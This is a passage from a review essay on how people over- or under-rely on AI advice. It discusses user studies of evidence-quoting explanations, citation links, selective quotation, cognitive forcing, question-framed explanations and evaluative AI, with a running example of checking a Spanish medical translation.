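People shown the paragraphs rejected about one right answer in six, compared with one in eleven for people with the full article. The gap was widest for answers that drew on several parts of the article, such as a list of threats to the animal. Three paragraphs can easily leave out one item on such a list, so they can confirm that a threat is in the article but are weak evidence that it isn't. Irons and colleagues suggest that people who couldn't confirm an answer tended to reject it.

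### Explanations with the evidence one click away

In those two studies, people did badly when they saw only the AI's explanation or reasoning and it was wrong, or even when they had evidence beside it. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) found a milder effect when the explanations themselves quoted the evidence. It is separate from the chatbot interviews by Warren, Eser and colleagues. The correlations in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* between people's trust in an AI system and their use of its advice, explanations and evidence also come from *Show me the evidence*.

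The 208 participants judged eight claims taken from professional fact-checking sites. For each claim, an open model, Qwen2.5-14B, gave a verdict of true or false and its certainty as a percentage. The model was right on half of the claims. Participants could either use its prediction or do more research. For every claim, they could click on a box to open two evidence documents in the same window.

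For one group, the explanation only restated the model's verdict and certainty. A second group got an explanation of the verdict, and a third got an explanation of what made the model more or less certain. The second and third groups' explanations quoted specific passages and cited the document each came from.

| | No explanation | Verdict explained | Uncertainty explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used right advice | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
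| Used wrong advice | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |
| Opened both documents for every claim | 83% | 57% | 55% |

The explanations had no significant effect on how often people used the AI's advice, whether that advice was right or wrong. But far fewer people opened all the documents when they had an explanation. Only three of the 208 never opened any.

Warren and colleagues conclude that explanations don't necessarily lead to over-reliance when people have access to evidence. That is a fair reading, but the experiment doesn't show that explanations are harmless. The group with explained verdicts used wrong advice 4 points more often than the group without explanations. If we treat each decision as independent, the 95% interval for that difference is about −4 to +12 points. This interval includes the increase of about 7 points that Kim and colleagues found when they added explanations to a chatbot's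 answers. The result does make it unlikely, at least for claims like these, that explanations have an effect as large as the one Irons and colleagues found.

Two features of the design make it hard to attribute this result to the evidence. Every group had the evidence, so the study did not test how people would react to the same explanations without it. The explanations were also unusual in quoting their sources, which let readers spot a bad argument by comparing the quote with the conclusion. One participant wrote, "Sometimes by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic."

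The option to do more research also matters, because someone with a vague doubt could choose it without working out the right answer. The raters at DeepMind could also skip a sentence or say that they couldn't confidently assess it, but the researchers asked them to avoid doing so. Asking a bilingual colleague is a good choice for the sender of a translation if she has one, so her situation is closer in this respect to Warren and colleagues' experiment.

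The drop in reading could still matter elsewhere. These documents were short, and an explanation that quoted the important lines might have made opening the second one unnecessary. If an explanation leaves out the line that contradicts it, people who don't open the document won't see that line. In an earlier version of the experiment, Warren and colleagues asked a few volunteers only whether each claim was true. Those volunteers often read the evidence and ignored the AI's verdict and explanation. The researchers then changed the question and added a limit of five minutes per claim to get people to consider the AI. With more time and a different question, people may well rely on the evidence more than the main experiment suggests.

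### Quotations that mislead

An accurate quotation can support a false conclusion if it leaves out part of what the text says. One claim in the experiment was that a windmill could spin until it falls apart without generating as much energy as it took to build. The claim came from a meme that misrepresented a real text. According to the evidence, the text said that a badly placed windmill might never generate that much energy, but that one on a good site could do so in three years or less.

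Warren and colleagues warn that cherry-picked evidence could be highly persuasive. Their participants were fairly alert to it, but the researchers expect it to be harder to detect in longer or more complex documents. The DeepMind checker could display only quotes that appeared word for word in its search results, which prevents invented quotations but not selective ones. Raters saw a warning that a genuine quote might still be untrustworthy, insufficient or irrelevant.

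A system doesn't have to intend to deceive anyone for its quotes to be selective. It only has to search until it finds support. If each page it reads has a probability $s$ of appearing to support the claim, and the pages are independent, the probability of finding at least one supporting page among $n$ is

$$P(\text{at least one}) = 1 - (1-s)^n$$

Suppose that 60% of pages support a typical true claim, and 10% appear to support a typical false one. If a reader who is 50% sure of a claim picks one page at random and finds support, she should become 86% sure, because support is six times as likely if the claim is true. But if a system reads 20 pages and shows her one that supports the claim, she should be only 53% sure, even if the quote she sees is the same. The system will find such a page almost every time for a true claim and 88% of the time for a false one.

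Knowing how the system chose the quote and how many pages disagreed would help her. In the DeepMind experiment, raters saw the full list of search results alongside the chosen quotes, so they could at least look at what the checker had left out. Irons and colleagues selected paragraphs by searching the article for the wording of the AI's answer, so a paragraph that contradicted the answer in different words could rank too low to appear.

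People also judge evidence by its appearance when they know little else about it. Warren and colleagues removed the source names so that participants wouldn't react to familiar ones, and told them to consider all the evidence reasonably reliable. Participants complained about the missing names, and some tried to guess a source's quality from its language and format. Many took statistics as a good sign. One said they would usually side with the AI if the evidence had "actual numbers and data from respectable sources", although the screen didn't show which sources were respectable.

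A sender checking a medical translation could make the same mistake with a dictionary entry. If the entry for *grave* listed only "solemn", she might conclude that *graves* was an odd word choice but not a dangerous one. The entry would be genuine but would omit the meaning that matters for symptoms.

### Links that reassure without being read

Quoted evidence shows the reader at least part of the source. Most chatbots and search engines give links instead, and a link can make an answer look well supported even if nobody opens it.

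Li and Aral (2025) report the largest experiment on this in *Human Trust in AI Search*. In spring 2024, they showed 4,927 American adults nine AI-written search answers from Google, on topics such as gun control, inflation and how often adults need vaccines. One group saw the answers with links to sources, and another saw the same answers without them. Participants rated how accurate, believable, unbiased, complete and trustworthy each answer was, and the average of the five ratings was the measure of trust.

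Links raised trust by 0.091 points on a scale from 1 to 7. Li and Aral also replaced one link with a bad one in some of the answers shown with links. The replacement was a broken link in five of the nine answers and led to an irrelevant page in two. Trust was 0.021 points lower when an answer had a bad link, a difference that could easily be chance. Li and Aral conclude that references increase trust even when they are invalid or hallucinated.

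The conclusion is somewhat stronger than the results support. An effect of 0.091 is less than a tenth of the typical spread in people's ratings. The main analysis gives a p-value below 0.001, but it treats each person's nine ratings as if they came from different people. When Li and Aral instead reshuffled which people belonged to which group, the p-value was 0.03, which still points to a real effect but with less certainty.

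The comparison of good and bad links also tested only one bad link per altered answer, and any others still worked, so it doesn't show how people would react to an answer whose links were all invented. By a rough calculation from the published standard error, one bad link could have lowered trust by as much as 0.05 points, more than half of what the links had added.

Most importantly, the text of the answers stayed the same, so a bad link didn't mean a false answer. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) nevertheless cites the experiment as implying that AI designs can increase trust in inaccurate information. They probably can, but Li and Aral measured trust ratings, not decisions. Kim and colleagues measured decisions and found that links *reduced* agreement with wrong answers, even though most participants never opened one. Both findings can be true if links make an answer look better in general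 but also prompt some people to check or reconsider it. In Li and Aral's experiment, people with links spent about six seconds longer on each answer.

Other studies also show that links can reassure people who don't read them. Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, watched 20 people use Microsoft's Copilot in a web browser. Citations made its answers seem more trustworthy, but participants didn't feel a need to check them. The layout of the sources may also matter. *Not All Transparency Is Equal* (2025) compared four ways of presenting sources with a version that had none, and only a sidebar made people agree more with the claims they were reading about.

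In everyday use, people rarely open the sources cited in AI search summaries. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analysed the web browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When Google displayed an AI summary, people clicked on one of its cited sources in about 1% of visits. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits with a summary, compared with 15% without one. This difference remained after the researchers allowed for the wording of the searches and for individual habits, though the data can't prove that the summaries caused it. Many of these searches were probably trivial, and it is sensible not to check something like a film's release date.

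Asking people to judge the answers raises the click rate only slightly. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, had 12 students assess the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. The highest click rate for any chatbot was about 12%, and students hovered over that chatbot's references to see a preview about 22% of the time. Their satisfaction with the answers mostly stayed above 4 out of 5. The study was small and preliminary, but its participants had an explicit reason to check the references.

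In Warren and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, nearly two-thirds of participants opened every document for every claim. Warren and colleagues suggest that having the evidence in the same window and explanations that referred to it helped, though people without explanations read even more. Participants also knew that their task was fact-checking, and they had only two documents per claim. A designer can't reproduce all of these conditions, but displaying the relevant passage next to the answer is fairly easy and removes the step at which most people stop.

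Reading a source isn't always an independent check, either. When participants in Seymour and colleagues' study did verify an answer, they often used the same sources as Copilot. If a source is wrong, checking the answer against it will confirm the mistake. A sender who looks up *graves* in the dictionary the AI quoted learns whether the quotation is accurate. She could also find out whether that dictionary left something out by checking a second one.

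## Why people follow explicit feedback too much or too little

If a highlight or an explanation flags *graves*, the sender can look the word up, accept the warning without checking it, or ignore it. Researchers have proposed four main reasons why people often choose badly, and each suggests a different remedy.

| Account | Why reliance goes wrong | What should improve it |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | Checking seems like more work than it is worth | Cheaper checks or higher stakes |
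| Verifiability | The feedback gives people no way to check the answer | Feedback that settles whether the answer is right |
| Cues | People take fluency, detail or agreement as signs of competence | Fewer persuasive cues, or cues that track accuracy |
| Disuse | People ignore feedback they can't interpret or have seen fail | Readable feedback with a better record |

More than one account can be true of the same decision, but they predict different results in a few cases, such as when an explanation is detailed but hard to check, or when people earn more for a right answer.

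### Checking only when it seems worth the effort

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that over-reliance is a choice people make, often without being aware of it, by weighing the work of checking against what they would gain from it. In many earlier experiments, checking the explanation took about as much work as doing the task, so people had little reason to check. If so, explanations should reduce over-reliance when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to check.

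One study used mazes to test over-reliance on AI in 731 people. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI suggested one, correctly 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, that route went through a wall. The study measured over-reliance as the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted.

On small mazes (10 × 10 squares) and medium ones (25 × 25), the highlighted route made no detectable difference to over-reliance. On large ones (50 × 50), it reduced over-reliance and raised accuracy. That is the predicted pattern, but the estimates for medium and large mazes have widely overlapping intervals, so the study doesn't establish that the route helped more on the large ones. The other four studies changed the cost of checking or the reward for it:

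| What changed | People | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Route written out ("left, up, right...") instead of highlighted | 340, half of them from the first study | More over-reliance on medium and large mazes |
| Part of the route beyond the wall marked in blue | 15 | Nobody accepted a wrong suggestion |
| Bonus per correct maze of $0.50 instead of $0.01 | 114 | Less over-reliance |
| Researchers measured the money value people put on explanations | 76 | Higher for easier explanations and harder mazes |

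The bonus result is the strongest evidence against a fixed mental bias, because people became more careful when offered a 49-cent bonus even though the display stayed the same.

However, mazes suit this account unusually well because every wrong route had a visible flaw, and anyone who found it could be certain that the route was wrong. A chatbot's wrong paragraph may have no such obvious flaw, and extra effort does little for people who have nothing reliable to check against. In the fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues, for example, a bonus didn't stop the AI's wrong verdicts and reasoning from misleading people.

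### Whether the feedback can settle the question

Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* argues that explanations must let people verify the AI's answer. A highlighted route through a maze does this, because anyone can quickly check it. Most AI explanations instead list the features that influenced the AI, which doesn't show whether the answer is right.

Fok and Weld sorted 29 published results by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. In 21 of them it didn't, and people with AI help failed to outperform both the AI alone and people alone. In five the explanation did let people verify the answer, and people with AI help outperformed both. In the other three, people with AI help outperformed both without verifiable explanations, but they may not have needed the explanations, since the AI's answer and confidence were enough for them to do so.

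The fit is perfect, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known, and some of the classifications were borderline. For multiple-choice questions about long texts, they counted a written rationale as unverifiable in one experiment and an interactive rationale as verifiable in another. The table summarizes the pattern well, but it is a weaker test than a prediction made in advance.

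Revealing an AI's reasons isn't enough for people to judge its answer correctly. In one example, an AI calls a film review positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects. The praise is real, but the review ends by calling the film terrible, so a reader who relies on the highlight may accept the wrong answer. Readers can also reject a right answer because the AI gives a bad reason for it.

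Often, too, only one of a check's possible results would settle whether the AI's answer is right. If the AI's route to an exit crosses a wall, another route to the same exit may still exist. If a flagged word in the notice is fine, the rest could still be wrong.

The sender is better placed than most users in one respect, because she can make the right decision without writing correct Spanish herself. Once she knows that the notice contains a serious error, the right decision is to ask for a review. Most users who reject an AI's answer still have to find the right one. Fok and Weld imagine two people sorting images into 1,000 categories with an AI that is right 10% of the time. Both can tell perfectly when it is right, yet the AI raises their accuracy only from 80% to 82% and from 50% to 55%.

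The written maze directions are a problem for a strict version of this account. They contained everything needed to check the suggestion, but people who had them accepted about as many wrong suggestions as people with no explanation. Fok and Weld can explain this because they treat verifiability as a matter of degree that depends partly on how much effort checking takes. The two accounts then differ mainly in emphasis, and together they imply that higher stakes will improve decisions only where people have a workable way to check the suggestion.

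### Fluency, detail and agreement as cues

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, suggest that people rarely analyse each explanation and instead form a general impression of the AI's competence, which the mere presence of an explanation can improve. If so, explanations should increase reliance on right and wrong advice by similar amounts, which is close to what Kim and colleagues found with their chatbot. In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, people likewise took agreement between two assessments as proof, although the agreement carried no information. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, cites research in which even explanations with no useful content made people overconfident.

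In the maze studies, long, detailed written directions didn't raise over-reliance above the level for a bare suggestion, which counts against a simple version of this account. One possible reason is that participants had already seen the AI fail, since they had practised with it and learned after each practice maze whether they were right. Another is that a string of lefts and rights doesn't sound knowledgeable in the way a fluent paragraph does.

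*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) examines which explanations people trust in a quiz tournament. In the tournament, 23 experienced players competed in teams, each with two AI teammates per game. The AIs used models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and gave an answer, a confidence score and an explanation. The researchers measured 57 features of each explanation and tested how well each feature, on its own, predicted whether the answer was right and whether the players chose it.

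A language model's ratings of the explanations predicted right answers well, both for understanding of the question (76% of predictions correct) and for coherence of reasoning (72%). A randomly chosen AI was right 59% of the time, so the ratings were better than guessing, but not by a huge margin. Players' choices were more closely linked to surface features, such as quotations (70%) and overlapping words (63%). Whether the explanation cited specific evidence was the only feature among the top six predictors of both right answers and players' choices.

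These are correlations, so the quotations may not have caused the trust. In one case, though, the players gave their reason. One AI agreed with the team's answer with 95% confidence, and the other gave a different answer with 80% confidence. The team switched to the second answer, which was right, because that AI had cited the wording of the question, a cue the players could check.

### Good advice that people ignore

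Under-reliance has had less attention than over-reliance, although older research on automation treats the two as equally basic and calls them disuse and misuse. In a 2015 paper that *Bias in the Loop* (2025) cites, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey coined the term "algorithm aversion" for one form of disuse, in which people wrongly avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes.

People sometimes don't use feedback because they can't interpret it. This probably happened with the highlights on Spanish text in the four-way translation experiment. Jain and colleagues suspect that their raters ignored two of the displays, the raw search results and the debate.

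The quiz players could read everything but still missed some good advice. On discussion questions, each team gave its own answer, saw the two AI answers, and then settled on a final one. First answers were right 42.8% of the time and final answers 81.7%, which is higher than the 77.6% a team would have reached by always picking the better AI answer with hindsight. Gor and colleagues report that teams kept a wrong answer despite a right suggestion 3.9% of the time, and gave up a right answer for a wrong one 1.7% of the time.

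The counts below, calculated from the paper's percentages, show where those mistakes occurred:

| Team's first answer | Support from the AIs | Cases | Right answers missed or given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | One AI agreed with it | 31 | 20 (64.5%) |
| Wrong | Neither agreed | 967 | 19 (2.0%) |
| Right | At least one agreed | 604 | 3 (0.5%) |
| Right | Neither agreed | 62 | 8 (12.9%) |

Missed help outnumbered misleading help by 39 to 11, partly because teams started out wrong more often than right. The published rates exaggerate the difference, because they seem to include cases where the error couldn't have happened. For example, both AIs supported at least 359 of the 666 right answers, so no suggestion could have misled the team on those. Without such cases, the rate of misleading help is about 4%. According to the paper, teams adopted a correct AI answer 94.4% of the time, which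 implies that they missed about 5.6%, so the rate of missed help was still higher, but not by much.

Half of the missed help came from the 31 cases in which one AI repeated the team's mistake while the other had the right answer. The team's own confidence mattered even more: 30 of the 39 misses came from the 178 wrong answers that teams had been confident about. When unsure, teams missed help only 1.1% of the time. The players used the AIs constantly and ignored good advice mainly when they already felt sure, especially if one AI agreed with them, so neither unreadable feedback nor distrust of AI explains the misses well. A sender who remembers some school Spanish could make the same mistake as the confident teams, while one who knows no Spanish is more like an unsure team.

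Teams in the tournament also muted AIs after watching them fail. On fast questions, an AI could answer without its team's approval, and a wrong answer ended the team's chance at the question. Muting the AI prevented this. When one AI answered "Willy Wonka", with 90% confidence, to a question about Christ, its team immediately asked to mute it. An AI's recent accuracy was the strongest predictor of whether its team muted it.

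Teams mostly showed good judgment in muting their AIs, although the muting looks like algorithm aversion. Eight of the nine teams scored more by muting than they would have by leaving their AIs active. 73% of the mutings came later than the ideal moment, so people usually gave a bad AI too many chances. Only 18% came too early, but those cut off a useful AI nearly ten questions too soon on average, in games of 20. Teams still saw a muted AI's suggestions on the discussion questions, so they could use its knowledge even if they distrusted its timing.

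### A break-even rule for showing verdicts

A display that makes people follow the AI more will reduce under-reliance and increase over-reliance, and a simple rule shows which effect is larger. Suppose the AI is right in a share $a$ of cases. If a display adds $c$ points of accuracy on those cases and costs $w$ points on the rest, it helps overall only when

$$a\,c > (1-a)\,w, \qquad\text{or}\qquad w < \frac{a\,c}{1-a}$$

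When Jain and colleagues showed fact-checkers the AI's reasoning and verdicts, $c$, the gain in accuracy on cases the AI got right, was 14.7 points. The AI was right on 60.5% of those doubtful sentences, so the display could lower accuracy on the AI's wrong cases by about 22 points before it did more harm than good. It lowered accuracy on those cases by about 16 points, which left a small net gain. At 87.7%, the AI's accuracy on all the sentences, the limit would be about 105 points, and no loss could cancel the gain because accuracy can't fall by more than 100 points.

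This assumes that $c$ doesn't change with $a$, which is probably too generous. An AI tends to be right more often on easier cases, where people also do better alone and so have less to gain. If $c$ fell to 5 points, the limit at 87.7% would be about 36 points, and a very misleading display might reach it.

Outperforming no help is also a weak test. Compared with quoted evidence alone, showing reasoning and verdicts raised people's accuracy by 6.7 points where the AI was right and lowered it by about 19 where the AI was wrong. By the same rule, evidence alone is the better of the two displays only when the AI's accuracy is below about 74%. Verdicts may therefore suit easy cases, while evidence may suit the doubtful ones that a system sends to people. The fact-checker was right on about 92% of the sentences it did not send to people.

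Jain and colleagues found that some other displays worked better than evidence on sentences where the AI was more confident. But choosing the display by confidence didn't improve their combined system, probably because the AI alone did better on those sentences than people did with any display. So in easy cases, showing a verdict is most useful when a person has to approve the output anyway.

The rule also counts every mistake equally. With $c$ at 14.7, $w$ at 16 and an AI that is right 87.7% of the time, the gains are about six and a half times the losses. If a mistake when the AI is wrong did seven times as much harm as a mistake when the AI is right, the display would do more harm than good. The difference in harm could easily be that large for discharge instructions, since a wrong dose is far worse than an unnecessary review.

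### Deciding before seeing the advice

Designers can also change when people see feedback. Cognitive forcing functions interrupt a quick judgment so that people think before they accept an answer. Doctors already use some, such as checklists and diagnostic time-outs.

Buçinca and colleagues tested three with 199 people, who looked at photographs of meals. Participants had to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it with a similar-tasting one that was low in them. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time and suggested replacements with a short explanation. With the forcing designs, people had to click to see the advice, make their own decision first, or wait 30 seconds. The three designs didn't differ detectably from each other, so the table combines them:

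| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing cut over-reliance by a quarter, but people still did much worse on questions the AI got wrong than people with no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so forcing must have lowered accuracy when the AI was right. A rough calculation from these averages gives an accuracy on those questions of 72% with immediate advice and 67% with forcing. By the break-even rule, forcing would then lower overall accuracy whenever the AI is right more than about 79% of the time.

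People disliked cognitive forcing less than later accounts suggest. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) says that people often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome. In the original data, people rated the system as more complex with forcing (2.95 out of 5) than without it (2.64). But the differences in how much they wanted to use the system (3.62 with forcing, 3.78 without) and how much they trusted it (3.72 and 3.91) could be due to chance. The trade-off described in the original paper's abstract comes largely from a correlation between liking or trusting a design more and doing worse with it when the AI was wrong.

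Buçinca and colleagues also report that forcing helped people more if they enjoy demanding thinking (a trait called need for cognition), though the difference depends on the measure. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct replacements from 2% to 11% among people high in the trait, and from 3% to 6% among those low in it. For finding the right ingredient, the gains were nearly equal (8% to 29% for the high group, and 9% to 26% for the low group). *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* cites other work in which people high in the trait gained more from explanations shown without a recommendation, so evidence without a verdict may also help some people more than others.

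Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment on psychiatric violence-risk decisions with 373 participants. Three forcing methods did not reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people low in need for cognition. *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles people give language models in decisions, cites work where forcing increased over-reliance and warns of alert fatigue among physicians.

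Another method is to show only part of an explanation, so that people have to work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested this with 264 people finding shortest paths and 210 people correcting spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced over-reliance compared with no explanation, but complete ones reduced it more. The effort account predicts this, because leaving out part of an explanation makes it harder to check.

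In the main translation experiments, people judged every translation unaided before they saw any feedback, which is a form of cognitive forcing. Most real interfaces would show the translation and the feedback together, so someone sending a translated message might follow a wrong label or explanation even more often than the participants did.

### Explanations framed as questions

A system can also turn its explanation into a question. It could ask the sender, "The original word is 'mild'. Does *graves* mean the same?" instead of telling her that *graves* means "severe". To answer, she has to think and perhaps check a dictionary.

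In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) asked 210 people to judge whether statements were logically valid. People who got questions from the AI were significantly better at recognising flawed statements than those who got ordinary AI explanations or no feedback. They also said they were more inclined to check the information in other sources.

People need to accept good statements as well as catch flawed ones. A question can suggest that something is wrong, and readers who become suspicious of everything will catch more flaws but also reject more good statements. Similarly, the explanations in the four-way translation experiment led people to reverse correct decisions to share. A fair test for translation would therefore include questions about both good and bad translations.

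Logic also suits this method because readers can often find a flaw in an argument by thinking about it, whereas someone who doesn't know Spanish can't work out what *graves* means that way. The questions won't cover errors that the system overlooks. Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning*, design guidance that recommends the technique, warns that attempts to reduce over-reliance can backfire and tells designers to test them with their own users.

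### Evidence for and against each option

Miller proposes a larger change, which he calls evaluative AI. He describes two imaginary friends, Bluster and Prudence. Bluster always tells you which decision is right and then defends it. Prudence asks what you are considering and gives you the evidence for and against it, and does the same for any alternative you suggest. When Miller asked the audience at a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster.

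For the health notice, a system like Prudence would give reasons to send it (the dosage and the dates match) and reasons to have it reviewed (*graves* usually means "severe"), without recommending either. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) set out to test a version that shows such evidence only when the person asks for it. Miller intends the approach for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where a person is accountable and has time to explore the options.

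*From Evidence to Decision* (2024), an early test of this approach, compared it with giving people a recommendation or an explanation alone. People given evidence for and against each option made the best decisions, as measured by a score that also takes their confidence into account. They over-relied less than people given a recommendation and took about as long. They also under-relied less than people given only an explanation.

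*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), a newer experiment, didn't reproduce the gain in accuracy. In it, 290 people decided whether sets of 16 words contained a given theme. One group had no AI, three had AI recommendations in different forms, and one explored the evidence without a recommendation. The AI was right 70% of the time. Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between any of the five groups, including the one without AI. People who explored the evidence took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for those with a plain recommendation.

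Benk and Miller argue that accuracy hides a difference in how people decided. They used signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell two cases apart from the amount of evidence a person wants before saying "yes". If $H$ is the share of real themes that people report, $F$ the share of absent themes they report by mistake, and $z$ converts a share into standard deviations, the two measures are

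$$\text{sensitivity} = z(H) - z(F), \qquad \text{threshold} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(F)\,]$$

A threshold of zero is neutral, and a higher one means that people want more evidence. All three groups with AI recommendations had significantly lower thresholds than people who had no AI, by 0.19 to 0.34. The threshold of the group that had AI but no recommendations was not significantly lower. Knowing more about the task improved sensitivity but had no effect on the threshold, so expertise didn't prevent the shift.

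The paper calls this shift a hidden bias, but it may not have been harmful here. Its statistical model starts from a threshold of 1.16. If that is close to the average without AI, people were much too reluctant to report a theme, and recommendations moved them slightly closer to neutral. The same shift would be dangerous for a forensic analyst who says "match" too easily, or for a sender who becomes more willing to call a translation safe. Exploring the evidence avoided the shift but took about 20 extra seconds per decision, which adds up to more than five hours for a thousand health notices.
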